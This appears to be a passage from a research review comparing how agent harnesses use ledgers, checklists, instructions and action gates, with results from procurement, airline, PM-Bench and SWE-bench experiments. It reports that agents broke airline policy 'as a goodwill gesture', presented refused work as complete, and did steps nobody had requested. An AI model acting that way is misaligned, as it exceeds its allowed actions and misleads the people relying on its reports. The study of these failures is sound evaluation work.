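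The agent is ready to answer when no blocking need is open, every slot is full and no conflict remains. With Uₜᵇ for the blocking needs in Uₜ, the rule is

ready(Sₜ) = (Uₜᵇ = ∅) ∧ complete(Fₜ) ∧ (Cₜ = ∅).

One question about a travel video is how many days separate a scene in Fiji from one in Los Angeles, how many full weeks that makes, and whether a leap day matters. The ledger starts with five open needs. At step 2 the agent finds a title card dated October 26, which closes the first need, and at step 3 a card dated January 15 closes the second. At step 4 it works out that the gap is 81 days, or 11 weeks and 4 days, with no leap day in between, which closes the other three. The agent answers at step 5.

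In another run, the system had to identify who played a certain character to answer a question about a Harry Potter film. One subtitle named Kenneth Branagh and another David Tennant, so the system held back its answer until further checks supported Branagh. The ledger also wrongly recorded a conflict between an end card that gave only "November 2010" and sources that gave exact dates. Resolving both issues took until step 14 of the 15 allowed. A rule that lets any conflict block an answer can therefore use up a run on a conflict that does not exist.

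The system built by Ma and colleagues can answer without closing every need. If repeated attempts fail to close a need, the system marks the need as unfillable and stops counting it. If it has blocked too many attempts to answer, it gives its best value and labels the answer as forced. Correct runs closed an average of only 66.2% of their declared needs, compared with 32.8% for incorrect runs, so the planner's initial checklist seems to include many needs that the answer does not require.

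### Fixed fields against free text

Ma and colleagues also tested the form of the record by running three versions of their system on OmniGAIA, a set of 360 questions, with the same models, tools and step limit. One version used the evidence ledger. In the second, the planner read a prose summary that a model rewrote after every tool result. In the third, the planner read the raw history of observations.

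| What the planner reads | Easy (122 questions) | Medium (160) | Hard (78) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence ledger | 91.0% | 78.8% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
| Prose summary | 77.0% | 63.1% | 65.4% | 68.3% |
| Raw history | 74.6% | 55.0% | 48.7% | 60.3% |

The comparison with the summary is more useful. The summary recorded confirmed facts, unfinished goals and whether the agent could try to answer, much the same content as the ledger. Ma and colleagues limited it to the ledger's length and kept the same checking and stopping rules. The ledger version still answered 47 more questions correctly, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Fixed fields may not be the whole explanation, though, because a program updates the ledger one entry at a time, while a model rewrites the whole summary and can lose information each time.

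The 21-point gap between the ledger and the raw history is harder to interpret, because the raw-history version also lacked the readiness rule and the final check of the answer. Ma and colleagues suggest that the ledger matters more as tasks get longer. Its lead over the raw history is consistent with this, at about 16 points on easy questions and 23 or 24 on the others. But its lead over the summary is smallest on the hard questions, at five questions out of 78.

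These results come from one question-answering benchmark, with GPT-5.2 as the planner. When the researchers kept the ledger but replaced the planner with the much weaker Qwen3-Omni-30B, accuracy fell to 14.7%, so a good record does not make up for poor planning.

Free text is still useful because it can explain why the agent chose one approach over another, which a list of steps and statuses does not record. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* has the agent write a plan document before it starts on a complex feature or a major restructuring of code. A program can check that every field in a ledger is filled in, but it has no simple way to check that a document's reasoning still holds.

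### Who may write

In Codex and Claude Code, the model that does the work usually also marks it as completed. In MechMath, only the orchestrator, not the agents doing the work, can change the ledger, and it must follow fixed rules. Software checks that every pending task has an owner and that the system can trace every blocked task. Cao and colleagues argue that this stops agents from using vague language to claim progress they haven't made.

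The rules can check whether an entry is complete, but not whether it is true. The orchestrator is also a language model, and it passes files between the other agents without reading them, so it relies on the agents that check the proofs. The strongest evidence comes from Lean, a proof checker, when the team translates a proof into a form that Lean can verify.

In *Omni-Decision*, a program called the reducer writes to the ledger, rather than a model. After each tool result, a critic decides whether the observation supports, contradicts or fails to address the open needs, and the reducer turns that verdict into an update. Ma and colleagues separate the critic from the planner so that the planner does not have to judge its own findings while choosing its next move. But both are the same underlying model in separate calls, so they may miss the same errors. Of the system's 67 wrong answers, the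 researchers traced nine to faulty checking, such as accepting weak evidence or missing a conflict, and three to stopping too early. Another 49 began with the system misreading the media or failing to find a fact on the web.

Limiting who can write to the record also keeps parallel agents from erasing each other's changes. If two agents each send a complete new list, the second list overwrites the first. Single-item updates with a named owner, as in Claude Code's Task tools, avoid most of these collisions while still letting more than one agent write.

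SuperBrowser updates its ledger as its Worker agent acts on web pages. Mostafa and Saha describe the ledger as read-only for the Planner, which seems to conflict with their statement that the Planner sets the plan. The Worker sees only the current subgoal, the last three steps, the five most recently used facts, and the dead ends for the page it is on. The Orchestrator, which assigns the work, sees everything.

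### Where the record lives

The simplest place to keep a record is the transcript, but compaction can remove it. Claude Code's model can retrieve the current task list at any time, so the harness must be storing a separate copy. SuperBrowser saves its ledger to disk at every update. It also keeps append-only logs of steps, facts and notes, so a developer can reconstruct a run after the details are gone from the agent's prompt. Files like these can also outlast a session.

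Before every model call, SuperBrowser puts the latest ledger into the system message at the start of the prompt, replacing the previous copy. Changing text near the start of a prompt normally makes caching less effective, but Mostafa and Saha report that about 87% of the prompt came from the cache.

A team may also have a record already, in a project tracker such as Jira or Linear. Vaughan (2026), in *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In*, advises developers to switch off Codex's planner if they have connected Codex to such a tracker, because two records of the same work compete. Vaughan gives the same advice for automated runs, where nobody looks at the plan panel and the planner's calls and instructions are "net cost with no benefit". That is true only if the plan does nothing for the agent.

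## Getting the agent to act on the record: showing, instructing and blocking

Whether a record helps an agent depends partly on how the harness uses it. The harness can show the record to the agent, turn it into an instruction for the current step, or block actions that conflict with it. Most systems use one of these methods, and their developers test the system as a whole. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the model, rules and tasks the same and changed only how strongly the harness used the record to steer the agent.

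### The test projects

In each test, an agent works through a procurement project for a simulated user. A brief lists the steps and their prerequisites, and the user then sends 44 messages, asking for steps out of order. Midway through, the user cancels one step and changes the prerequisites of others. In a ten-step project, 16 of the messages concern a particular step.

Every project contains the same traps: two requests for steps whose prerequisites are unfinished, two new mentions of finished steps, and a question about the cancelled step. It also contains one genuine order to redo a step, so an agent can't pass by refusing every repeat.

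The harness tracks the project with a state machine G = (V, E, σ, α):

- V is the set of steps in the brief.
- E is the set of prerequisite links, where (u, v) means that step v requires step u.
- σ gives each step a status: to do, blocked, done or cancelled.
- α is the set of finished steps that the user has explicitly ordered again in the current message.

The harness works out each step's status from the brief, the user's messages and the receipts, so nobody sets it by hand. If the user asks for a step whose status is "to do" or α, the agent should carry it out exactly once. Otherwise it should only confirm that the step is finished, name the missing prerequisites, or decline because the step is cancelled.

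To carry out a step, the agent writes a line with two codes. One identifies the step and appears only in the brief, and the other is a work-order number that changes with every request. A valid line serves as the receipt. Scoring is exact because a program can compare the codes without another model judging the reply. However, the receipt is weaker than a shop's confirmation number because the agent writes it itself and no outside system has to do anything.

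Zhang and colleagues compared four conditions:

- **Transcript:** the agent has only the brief and the conversation.
- **Checklist:** the harness adds an accurate list of every step and its status to each user message.
- **Instruction:** the harness works out which step the message refers to and adds one line, such as an order to carry out the step now or a warning that it is already done.
- **Gate:** the harness adds the same line and also refuses any booking that breaks the rules. It tells the agent about the refusal in the next message.

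The checklist comes from the program that generated the project, so it is always right. The instruction and the gate use a record that the agent's own model builds from the brief. They also depend on a matcher, an extra model call that decides which step a message refers to.

### A finished step, mentioned again

The insurance certificate from the first section is one of these traps, set in a ten-step project. The agent obtains the certificate at message 15, and the user mentions it again at message 20 with a new work-order number. The brief tells the agent to confirm a finished step, not book it again, unless the user orders a redo. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, handled the message as follows:

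| Condition | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Books the step under the new number | Repeats the step |
| Checklist | Notes that the step is "already marked DONE in the checklist", then books it | Repeats the step |
| Instruction | Confirms completion under the old number | Correct |
| Gate | Quotes the old receipt as previously recorded | Correct, with nothing for the gate to refuse |

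To find out why agents fall for this trap, Zhang and colleagues took 248 such messages from runs where the agent had only the transcript. They kept the earlier conversation fixed, changed one thing at a time, and sampled eight replies to each version.

| What changed | Replies that repeated the step |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% |
| Checklist added to the user's message | 10% |
| Checklist added to the system prompt | 21% |
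| Instruction added to the user's message | 1% |
| Instruction added to the system prompt | 9% |
| Agent's earlier booking rewritten as ordinary prose | 36% |
| Agent's earlier booking erased | 79% |

When the researchers reran the unchanged messages without random sampling, the agent repeated the step 52 times. In 42 of those replies, it never mentioned that the step was already done. It treated the message as a new order, checked that the prerequisites were complete, and booked the step again. The last two rows suggest the agent relies heavily on its own earlier booking line to tell what is finished. An accurate checklist only partly replaces that line.

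The position of the text also matters. In full runs, moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt cut success on ten-step projects from 84% to 39%. This is a reason to test SuperBrowser's choice to put its ledger in the system message, although its models and tasks are different.

The smaller Qwen3.6-35B repeated the step in 47% of replies, often for a different reason. In 58 of the 103 repeats examined, it wrote correctly that the step was done, then wrote the booking line anyway. When it had to call a tool instead of writing a line, it repeated the step only 2% of the time, so the text format causes many of its errors.

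### Success rates

Zhang and colleagues count a project as a success only if the agent handles every step correctly, with no repeats, omissions or forbidden actions. Given only the transcript, Qwen3-235B handled 91% of the relevant messages correctly but completed only 38% of the projects without an error. The table gives the results for ten-step projects, with 128 projects in each cell. "With reasoning" means the model writes out its reasoning before every reply.

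| Condition | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instruction | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Gate | 98% | 95% | 98% |

For Qwen3-235B without reasoning, each row is significantly better than the one above it. For Qwen3.6-35B, the checklist's seven-point lead over the transcript could be due to chance, but the two larger jumps are significant. With reasoning, no difference between neighbouring rows is significant. The 15-point gap between transcript and gate is probably real, since it is nearly four standard errors if the two sets of runs are treated as independent.

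Unlike the other scores, the 98% with the gate measures how accurate the harness's record is and reflects little of the agent's own judgement. A program with no memory that books every request scores 99% with the same gate, because the gate blocks the invalid bookings.

Some of the differences also depend on how refusals are scored. An agent sometimes declines a cancelled step but quotes its codes in the refusal, and the main scoring counts this as carrying out the step. When the researchers counted such replies as refusals, Qwen3-235B without reasoning scored 50%, 79%, 90% and 98%. With this scoring, only the checklist's gain over the transcript is significant at ten steps.

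A version with real tools avoids this ambiguity, because the agent has to call a tool that writes to a file. Over 50 projects, Qwen3-235B scored 34% with the transcript, 62% with the checklist, 96% with the instruction and 98% with the gate. The large gain from instructions therefore holds up for this model, but the gate's extra gain does not. The gate never had to refuse a call in these runs.

In the tool version, Qwen3.6-35B scored 88% with either the instruction or the gate. When the user asked for a blocked step, the agent sometimes completed the missing prerequisites itself and then did the step. The gate allowed each call because each was valid when made. With a stricter gate that also refused any step the user had not asked for, the model scored 96%, though with 50 projects that gain could be chance.

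The instruction both identifies the step and tells the agent what to do about it. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues added a line to the checklist that only named the step. With Qwen3-235B, this lowered success on ten-step projects to 34%. The line helped Qwen3.6-35B, but that model still reached only 51% on 15-step projects, compared with 75% with the full instruction. Most of the gain therefore comes from telling the agent what to do.

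The instruction also uses fewer tokens than repeating the checklist. On ten-step projects, adding the full checklist to every message raised the agent's token use by about a third, because the old copies stay in the conversation. The instruction and the gate used no more tokens than the transcript, even with a generous allowance for the matcher, because the agent's replies were shorter.

For a model that reasons, one sentence in the brief made as much difference as any of these mechanisms. Adding the rule that each step happens only once raised Qwen3-235B with reasoning from 29% to 80% on the transcript alone. The researchers also changed the timing of the traps, but in runs without reasoning this accounted for only three points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model they tested, went from 16 of 32 projects to all 32 when it reasoned. Newer models may therefore need less help with this kind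 of task than the table suggests.

### Ledgers that the agent writes itself

In another condition, the agent kept its own ledger by adding short status lines to its replies. The harness showed it the resulting list, unchecked, in every message. Qwen3-235B without reasoning completed 70% of 10-step projects this way, compared with 55% when it received the accurate checklist. On 15-step projects, it completed 79%, compared with 59%. Both differences are significant.

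Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing a status commits the agent to it more strongly than reading one does. The trap experiment fits this, because erasing the agent's own booking line hurt far more than adding a checklist helped. A comparison of two memory systems, each added to the full transcript of ten-step projects, fits it too. One system retrieved the agent's past exchanges word for word and raised success from 38% to 67%. The other, Mem0, retrieved a model's restatement of what had happened and reached only 43%, not significantly better than the transcript alone.

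The repeated steps support the same conclusion. With word-for-word retrieval, the agent repeated a step only when the retrieved text lacked that step's receipt. With Mem0, it repeated steps in 28 cases even though the retrieved text named the step and its receipt number.

However, the self-written ledger's advantage is less certain than the explanation for it. If replies that refuse but still quote a code count as refusals, the self-written ledger scores 81% on ten-step projects and the supplied checklist 79%. Most of the 15-point gap therefore comes from how often the agent quotes a new booking code while declining. The safer conclusion, still surprising, is that an unchecked ledger did about as well as a perfect one.

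Writing an entry also doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it. On ten-step projects, the agent repeated a finished step 26 times when the user mentioned it, and in 24 of those cases it had already marked the step as done in its own ledger. The self-written ledger also used about 50% more prompt tokens than the checklist on 15-step projects. Results for this condition cover only Qwen3-235B without reasoning, so the status lines may help partly by giving the model somewhere to work things out before the next message. A test with reasoning switched on would help to settle this.

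### Wrong records and misread requests

An instruction works only if the agent follows it. In one set of ten-step projects, Qwen3-235B followed 95% of the instructions not to act. Each project contained about five of these instructions, and a project fails if the model breaks even one; it followed all of them in 110 of 128 projects. On 15-step projects, Qwen3.6-35B followed 85% of such instructions and DeepSeek V4 Pro followed all of them.

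The gate doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, so its weak point is the record. Zhang and colleagues tested this by randomly corrupting the record during 15-step projects, switching steps between done and not done and deleting prerequisite links.

| Average errors added per project | Projects completed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 0.8 | 72% |
| 1.9 | 41% |
| 6.5 | 6% |

The type of error matters more than the number. Among projects with exactly one error, a step falsely marked as done ruined 12 of 12, a finished step marked as unfinished ruined 7 of 14, and a deleted prerequisite ruined none of 16. A false "done" does so much damage because the harness instructs the agent not to do the step, and the agent complies, so the step is never done.

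A simple safeguard, then, would be to recompute each step's status from the harness's log of receipts, which is kept separately and was not corrupted. Doing so would have corrected 409 of the 417 affected decisions in the first three levels of corruption. The researchers calculated this from the saved runs and did not rerun the projects.

Rewording the user's requests caused trouble of another kind. The original requests came from fixed templates, and the matcher identified the right step every time. The researchers then had another model rephrase them, for example turning "place the main equipment order" into "the major equipment acquisition". The matcher still got nearly 98% right, but the effect on 15-step projects was large:

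| Condition | Template wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 41% | 50% |
| Checklist | 62% | 61% |
| Instruction | 92% | 58% |
| Gate | 100% | 78% |

Only the drops in the last two rows are significant. An agent working from the transcript can read the rephrased request and find the right step. With an instruction or a gate, one wrong match produces an order about the wrong step, such as a warning that the work is already done, and the agent skips a step it still has to do. The gate remained the best condition, but the instruction lost its lead over the checklist. Real users often rephrase requests, so these figures are probably a better guide to practice than the earlier ones.

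The gate also doesn't stop an agent from guessing what a user meant. Zhang and colleagues added requests that could refer to either of two permitted steps, where the agent should ask which one. Agents behind the gate picked a step without asking in 32 of 111 cases, about as often as agents with only the transcript. The researchers recommend that a gate show the user which step it has matched and ask for clarification when no step clearly matches.

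A refusal can also mislead the user, because the agent learns of it only in the next message and its current reply may still present the work as complete. This happened in 70 of 86 refused bookings with Qwen3.6-35B on 15-step projects. When the harness reported the refusal immediately and let the agent rewrite its reply, none of the replies presented the refused work as complete, and the success rate stayed the same.

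None of these experiments tests how agents recover when a permitted step fails. In the main study, the agent carries out a step by writing a line, which cannot fail, and in the tool version the tools never fail. The state machine also has no status for a step that the agent tried and failed to complete. The results show only how well agents avoid forbidden or repeated work.

### Checking actions against an airline's rules

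To see whether the gate works outside their own test, Zhang and colleagues added it to the airline tasks in τ²-bench. The agent's model turned the airline's written policy into 16 rules for the six tools that change bookings, such as the rule that a basic-economy passenger cannot change flights. The researchers compared four versions with Qwen3-235B on 50 tasks, running each task twice:

| Version | Tasks passed | Runs with a wrong change | Rule-breaking changes made |
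|---|---|---|---|
| No added rules | 39% | 54% | 26 |
| Rules and booking status shown | 52% | 38% | 4 |
| Warning that the agent can override | 49% | 44% | 8 |
| Gate | 54% | 35% | 0 |

All three additions improved the pass rate, but the differences between them are within the margin of error. The gate's advantage is that it let no rule-breaking changes through. When the agent could override a warning, it sometimes gave in to the customer. In one run, it decided to go ahead with an ineligible cancellation "as a goodwill gesture".

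The same gate made no significant difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which passed 73% of runs without it and 75.5% with it. Only 3.5% of that model's runs broke a rule the gate could detect. Most of its mistakes were wrong details in a permitted action, such as the wrong flight or payment method. It also did better without a gate than Qwen3-235B did with one, so on these tasks the choice of model mattered more than the gate.

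*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design. It shows the agent a ledger of customer records and checks every change against it. A program fills the ledger using only the results of successful lookups. After the agent changes a booking, the ledger keeps the old details until the agent looks the booking up again, so it never records a change just because the agent requested one.

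The gate checks each call that would make a change, then allows it, sends it back with the rule it breaks, or blocks it. In one τ²-bench run, a customer demands a refund for a basic-economy ticket with no insurance, long after the 24-hour cancellation period. The agent tries to cancel, the gate blocks the call, and the agent explains the policy and passes the customer to a supervisor. The run passes the test because nothing should have changed.

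Uddin and colleagues tested three open models on airline, retail, telecom and telehealth tasks, running each task four times. On average across the four areas, the ledger raised the share of runs passed by 3.4 to 7.3 percentage points, and the share of tasks passed on all four attempts by 5.6 to 8.3 points. The gains were largest in retail, where one model rose from 34% to 58%. But in telecom, the share of runs passed fell for all three models, by 4 to 14 points.

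The gate had no rules for telehealth, so the agent only saw the ledger in those tasks, but its pass rate still rose by 7.5 to 10 points. This is weak evidence that showing the agent the ledger helps without a gate, because there were only 20 telehealth tasks.

Missed actions made up 70.3% of the remaining failures, and wrong details in an action another 20.4%. Typically, the agent looked up the right records, ran into a complication such as a limit on payment methods, and handed the customer to a human instead of completing the part that was allowed. A gate only blocks wrong actions, so it can't make the agent take the ones it misses.

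### PM-Bench

All of these tests have rules that a program can check, such as whether a step is finished or a ticket is refundable. Many everyday tasks depend instead on noticing the right moment to act. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests this with a simulated week adapted from a board game that psychologists use to study prospective memory, the ability to remember to do things later.

The week has 80 steps and 81 scored tasks. At each step the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and chooses one of three everyday activities to move on. It must also pick the actions that are due now, such as taking an antibiotic at breakfast, from a menu that includes distractors. During the week, 11 messages cancel or change earlier tasks. Some tasks depend on the time or on a source such as email or a delivery tracker, and the agent sees these only if it asks.

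The main score, Set-F1, combines correct selections (TP), wrong ones (FP) and missed ones (FN) over the whole week:

Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

If three tasks are due and the agent picks two of them and nothing else, the score is 80%. If it picks one of them plus a distractor, the score is 40%. An agent can't score well by choosing everything or by doing nothing.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in several setups. In the todo-ledger setup, the model rewrites a list of pending tasks at every step, with the time or cue for each. In the "optional heartbeat" setup, it can switch on a regular reminder to check the hidden sources. In another setup, three helper agents suggest what to check and a coordinator decides.

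| Setup | Average Set-F1 | Wrong selections, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60.0% | 199 |
| Todo ledger | 62.8% | 134 |
| Optional heartbeat | 65.1% | 178 |
| Automatic heartbeat every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 |
| Three helpers and a coordinator | 45.2% | 273 |

The ledger had the fewest wrong selections of any setup. It raised the scores of six models and lowered those of the other two, GPT-5.3-Codex and Mistral Large, which scored highest without it. The optional heartbeat's lead comes almost entirely from the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. Without that model, the ledger would be slightly ahead, at 65.0% against 64.1%. Each model ran only once per setup, so small differences for a single model mean little.

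The ledger's format may have made it less effective. The prompt limits it to five entries, while the week averages about 12 tasks a day, so the model has to decide which reminders to drop. The ledger also identifies each task by its number on the current menu, and those numbers change every day. This could explain why the ledger setup completed only 37.5% of tasks carried over from an earlier day, compared with 44.6% for the single agent, although there are only seven such tasks per model.

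Zhang and colleagues ran their own conditions on the same week. A model built a record of each task, its trigger and its status from the text the agent saw, and the harness showed this record at every step. In the instruction condition, the matcher also announced which tasks were due. One gate refused any selection that the matcher had not judged to be due, and another refused only tasks recorded as finished or cancelled. The scores are averages of four runs:

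| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 67% | 63% |
| Self-written ledger | 71% | 66% |
| Record shown | 77% | 72% |
| Instruction | 71% | 72% |
| Gate based on the matcher's judgement | 70% | 55% |
| Gate based on recorded status | 72% | 66% |

Showing the agent the record worked best for Qwen3-235B and tied for best for Qwen3.6-35B. It reduced Qwen3-235B's false alarms from about eight per run to one, because the agent could see what each task was waiting for. It did not get the agent to check the hidden sources, and the agent still missed all 15 tasks that depended on them.

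Instructions led Qwen3-235B to check more often, and it missed fewer tasks. But only 72% of the matcher's announcements were right, and the agent acted on the wrong ones too. With Qwen3.6-35B, the matcher found just over a third of the tasks that were due, so the gate that relied on the matcher refused about 17 correct selections per run.

The stricter methods also had less to prevent in PM-Bench, which removes a task from the menu once the agent has completed it. The agent therefore can't repeat finished work, which was the main failure in the procurement projects. The supplied record beat the self-written ledger this time, but only the ledger was limited to five entries. The reversal may therefore be due more to that limit than to who writes the record. The test also covers only one week, and the researchers chose the keywords that trigger updates to the record with that week's wording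 in mind.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that keeps a list of pending intentions, each linked to the messages that support it. On the same week, the system reaches an average Set-F1 of 73% over five models, compared with 48% without any memory. For each intention that might be due, a model decides whether to act, wait or check something. Another model call then reviews the chosen actions and can drop any that the evidence does not support.

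Their ablation suggests that the list contributes only a small part of this gain. Discarding pending intentions at every new event lowered the score by only about two points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Replacing the messages linked to each intention with the most recent messages lowered Haiku's score by more than eight points and more than doubled its false alarms. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from judging each action against the right evidence. With the two Claude models, the system also learned from the benchmark's scoring after each simulated day, which the systems it was compared with could not do.

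Bei and colleagues also tested leaving finished intentions on the list, and false alarms rose with both Claude models. Their system removes a one-off intention as soon as the agent issues the action, though they note that this doesn't confirm that the action achieved its purpose. In PM-Bench this does no harm, because a correct selection always works. But a real order can be rejected, and without a receipt the agent would drop the task from its list with the work still undone.

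## Checking whether the agent follows its plan

In many agents, the plan is a few lines in the system prompt, and no gate stops the model from ignoring it. SWE-agent, an open-source harness for fixing software issues, works this way. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) measured how closely models follow SWE-agent's plan and what happens when the plan changes. Their 16,991 runs covered four models, eight versions of the plan and 531 issues (all 500 in SWE-bench Verified and 31 from SWE-bench Pro).

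The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Devstral-small, a coding model from Mistral. The developer supplies the plan, which stays fixed for the whole run. A ledger differs in that the agent revises it as it learns more.

### Turning a run into phases

The standard plan has four phases:

- **Navigate (N):** find and read the files relevant to the issue.
- **Reproduce (R):** write a new test that fails because of the bug.
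- **Patch (P):** edit the code to fix the bug.
- **Validate (V):** run the new test again, and write others, to check the patch.

A program labels each action with a letter for its phase, so a run becomes a string of letters. In one successful run, the agent read a file (N), wrote and ran a test (R), edited the code (P), tested it more thoroughly (V), edited it again (P) and reran the test (V). Running the project's existing tests gets a separate label because the plan doesn't mention it.

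Liu and colleagues then compute three measures. Φ is the set of planned phases, m is how many there are, and L is the set of phases that appear in the run:

- Coverage = |Φ ∩ L| / |Φ|, the share of planned phases that the agent carried out at all.
- Order = LIS(i₁, …, iₘ) / m, where iₖ is the step at which planned phase k first appears. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which here means the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order.
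- Fidelity = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ L|, which falls when the agent does kinds of work outside the plan.

The overall score is their geometric mean, (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3). The paper's three example runs score as follows:

| What the agent did | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall | Issue fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N R P V P V | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Wrote a test at step 1, before reading the code at step 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 | No |
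| Read the code, patched it and submitted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 | No |

In the second run, N, R, P and V first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, which contains three of the four steps, so the order score is 3/4. The third agent skipped reproduction and validation, so its overall score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

A skipped phase lowers both coverage and order, so it reduces the score twice. Order depends only on when each phase first appears, so an agent could stall, alternating between patching and validating fifty times, and still get a perfect score.

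Fidelity also drops when an agent takes a useful step that the plan omits. An agent that follows all four phases and also runs the project's existing tests gets 4/5 for fidelity and at most 0.93 overall. Devstral-small scored about 0.93 under the standard plan, with near-perfect coverage and order. Liu and colleagues regard running the existing tests as useful and conclude that the standard plan is incomplete.

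### Compliance and success

The next table gives the average overall score on SWE-bench Verified under five versions of the plan. In each cell, the first number is for runs that fixed the issue and the second for runs that did not.

| Plan | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Devstral-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.92 / 0.90 |
| Without reproduction | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
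| Without validation | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| With existing tests added | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| With a closing summary added | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.89 |

The table gives little support for Liu and colleagues' conclusion that following the plan helps all four agents fix more issues. Without DeepSeek-R1, the gap between successful and failed runs is never more than 0.04, and in four of the fifteen comparisons the failed runs followed the plan more closely. DeepSeek-R1's gaps are large mostly because many of its runs broke down early, as explained below, which left them with few phases and no fix.

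Comparisons between models also show no consistent link between compliance and success. Under the standard plan, Devstral-small had the highest compliance and the highest success rate (64.8%). But DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely than GPT-5 mini and fixed only 38.4% of the issues, while GPT-5 mini fixed 56.3%.

GPT-5 mini seems to adapt the plan to the issue. It often skips the reproduction test on easy issues and writes one more often on hard ones. On easy issues, its successful runs scored 0.75 for plan compliance and its failed runs 0.81, so skipping a phase did no visible harm. On hard issues, its successful runs scored 0.83 and its failed runs 0.68. DeepSeek-V3 had a similar gap on hard issues, with 0.88 for successful runs and 0.64 for failed ones. Following the plan may help on hard issues, but failure can also lower compliance, because an agent that never finds the bug may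 run out of time before it has a patch to validate.

### Removing the plan

Experiments that change the plan avoid this problem because the agent doesn't choose which plan it gets. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan and left only a general instruction to fix the issue, all four models fixed fewer issues. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, larger for DeepSeek-V3 and largest for DeepSeek-R1.

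The phases the models went through in these runs suggest why. Devstral-small mostly went through all four phases anyway, and GPT-5 mini went through most of them, though it often skipped reproduction. Liu and colleagues attribute this to habits learned in training. The two DeepSeek models often went straight from navigation to a patch, and their runs became shorter. A plan can therefore help a model that follows it only loosely, perhaps by keeping the model from submitting the first patch it thinks of.

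Removing the plan also removes words about testing and checking, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the sequence of steps. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) describes a useful control for a similar comparison. Some agents get a plan written in advance, and others get a sham plan made of shuffled words from the task's policy, with the same word count and surrounding text. If the real plan does better than the sham one, its content must be responsible.

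Each model also fixed some issues only without the plan. To see how many of these fixes could be luck, Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and kept only the issues that had the same outcome every time.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Devstral-small | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues with the same outcome in all three standard runs (of 500) | 323 | 287 | 308 | 401 |
| Fixed only without the plan | 23 | 11 | 28 | 34 |
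| Of these, stable across runs | 4 | 7 | 16 | 4 |

Most of these cases are due to luck, and probably some of the stable ones are too. If an agent fixes an issue on a quarter of its attempts, with or without a plan, there is about a one-in-ten chance that it will fail three times with the plan and succeed on one attempt without it.

Liu and colleagues read the runs and found a common cause for the rest. The standard plan tells the agent to reproduce the bug first, but writing a correct reproduction test is difficult. The agent wrote a wrong test, then kept changing its patch to pass it. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

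Liu and colleagues suspect contamination, meaning that the model saw the fix, or a successful run on the same issue, during training. This is possible because the issues in SWE-bench Verified come from public projects. But the fix may also have been obvious from the issue description, in which case the test only added another opportunity for error. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

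### When part of a plan is worse than none

Liu and colleagues found that an incomplete plan can be worse than no plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote reproduction tests without a plan, but when they were given one that went straight from navigation to patching, they wrote fewer and their success rates fell noticeably. A model with no plan can fall back on what it learned in training, but a plan with a missing phase steers it away from that phase because the model in effect treats the plan as complete.

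An agent that works from a written record might be less likely to run the tests if its todo list omits them than if it had no list.

The harm depends on which phase is missing from the plan and how much the model relies on it. GPT-5 mini did much worse without validation, which it uses to find bad patches and improve them. The missing reproduction phase hurt Devstral-small more. DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse with a plan that lacked validation, but substantially worse with no plan.

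DeepSeek-R1's results are hard to use here. Without the reproduction phase, it wrote tool calls as ordinary text instead of in the required format in 349 of the 500 runs, and the harness ended runs after repeated errors. Liu and colleagues think that removing the phase destabilised how the model works with the harness. But the same failure occurred in 413 runs when the only change was to ask for a summary at the end. That request should not affect how the model formats its first commands, so the failures probably reflect a fragile tool format that any change to the prompt can disrupt.

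### Adding and reordering phases

One version of the plan included running the project's existing tests at the start and end. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already did something like this, and their success rates barely changed. DeepSeek-V3 did considerably worse. Liu and colleagues think that the long test output, arriving before the agent had looked for the bug, led it to try to fix the test environment. They conclude that an extra phase helps only if it matches what the model already tends to do. Asking for a summary of the changes made little difference, since the work was finished by then, except with DeepSeek-R1.

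In another version, the agent was supposed to patch first and write the reproduction test afterwards. Devstral-small covered almost every phase but scored only 0.75 for order on the issues it fixed. A run that keeps the usual order scores exactly 0.75, so the model seems to have ignored the change almost every time. Its success rate fell moderately, as did GPT-5 mini's. DeepSeek-V3 followed the new order more often and fixed 196 issues instead of 191, but its success rate on the issues with stable outcomes barely changed, from 38.3% to 38%.

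### Repeating the plan

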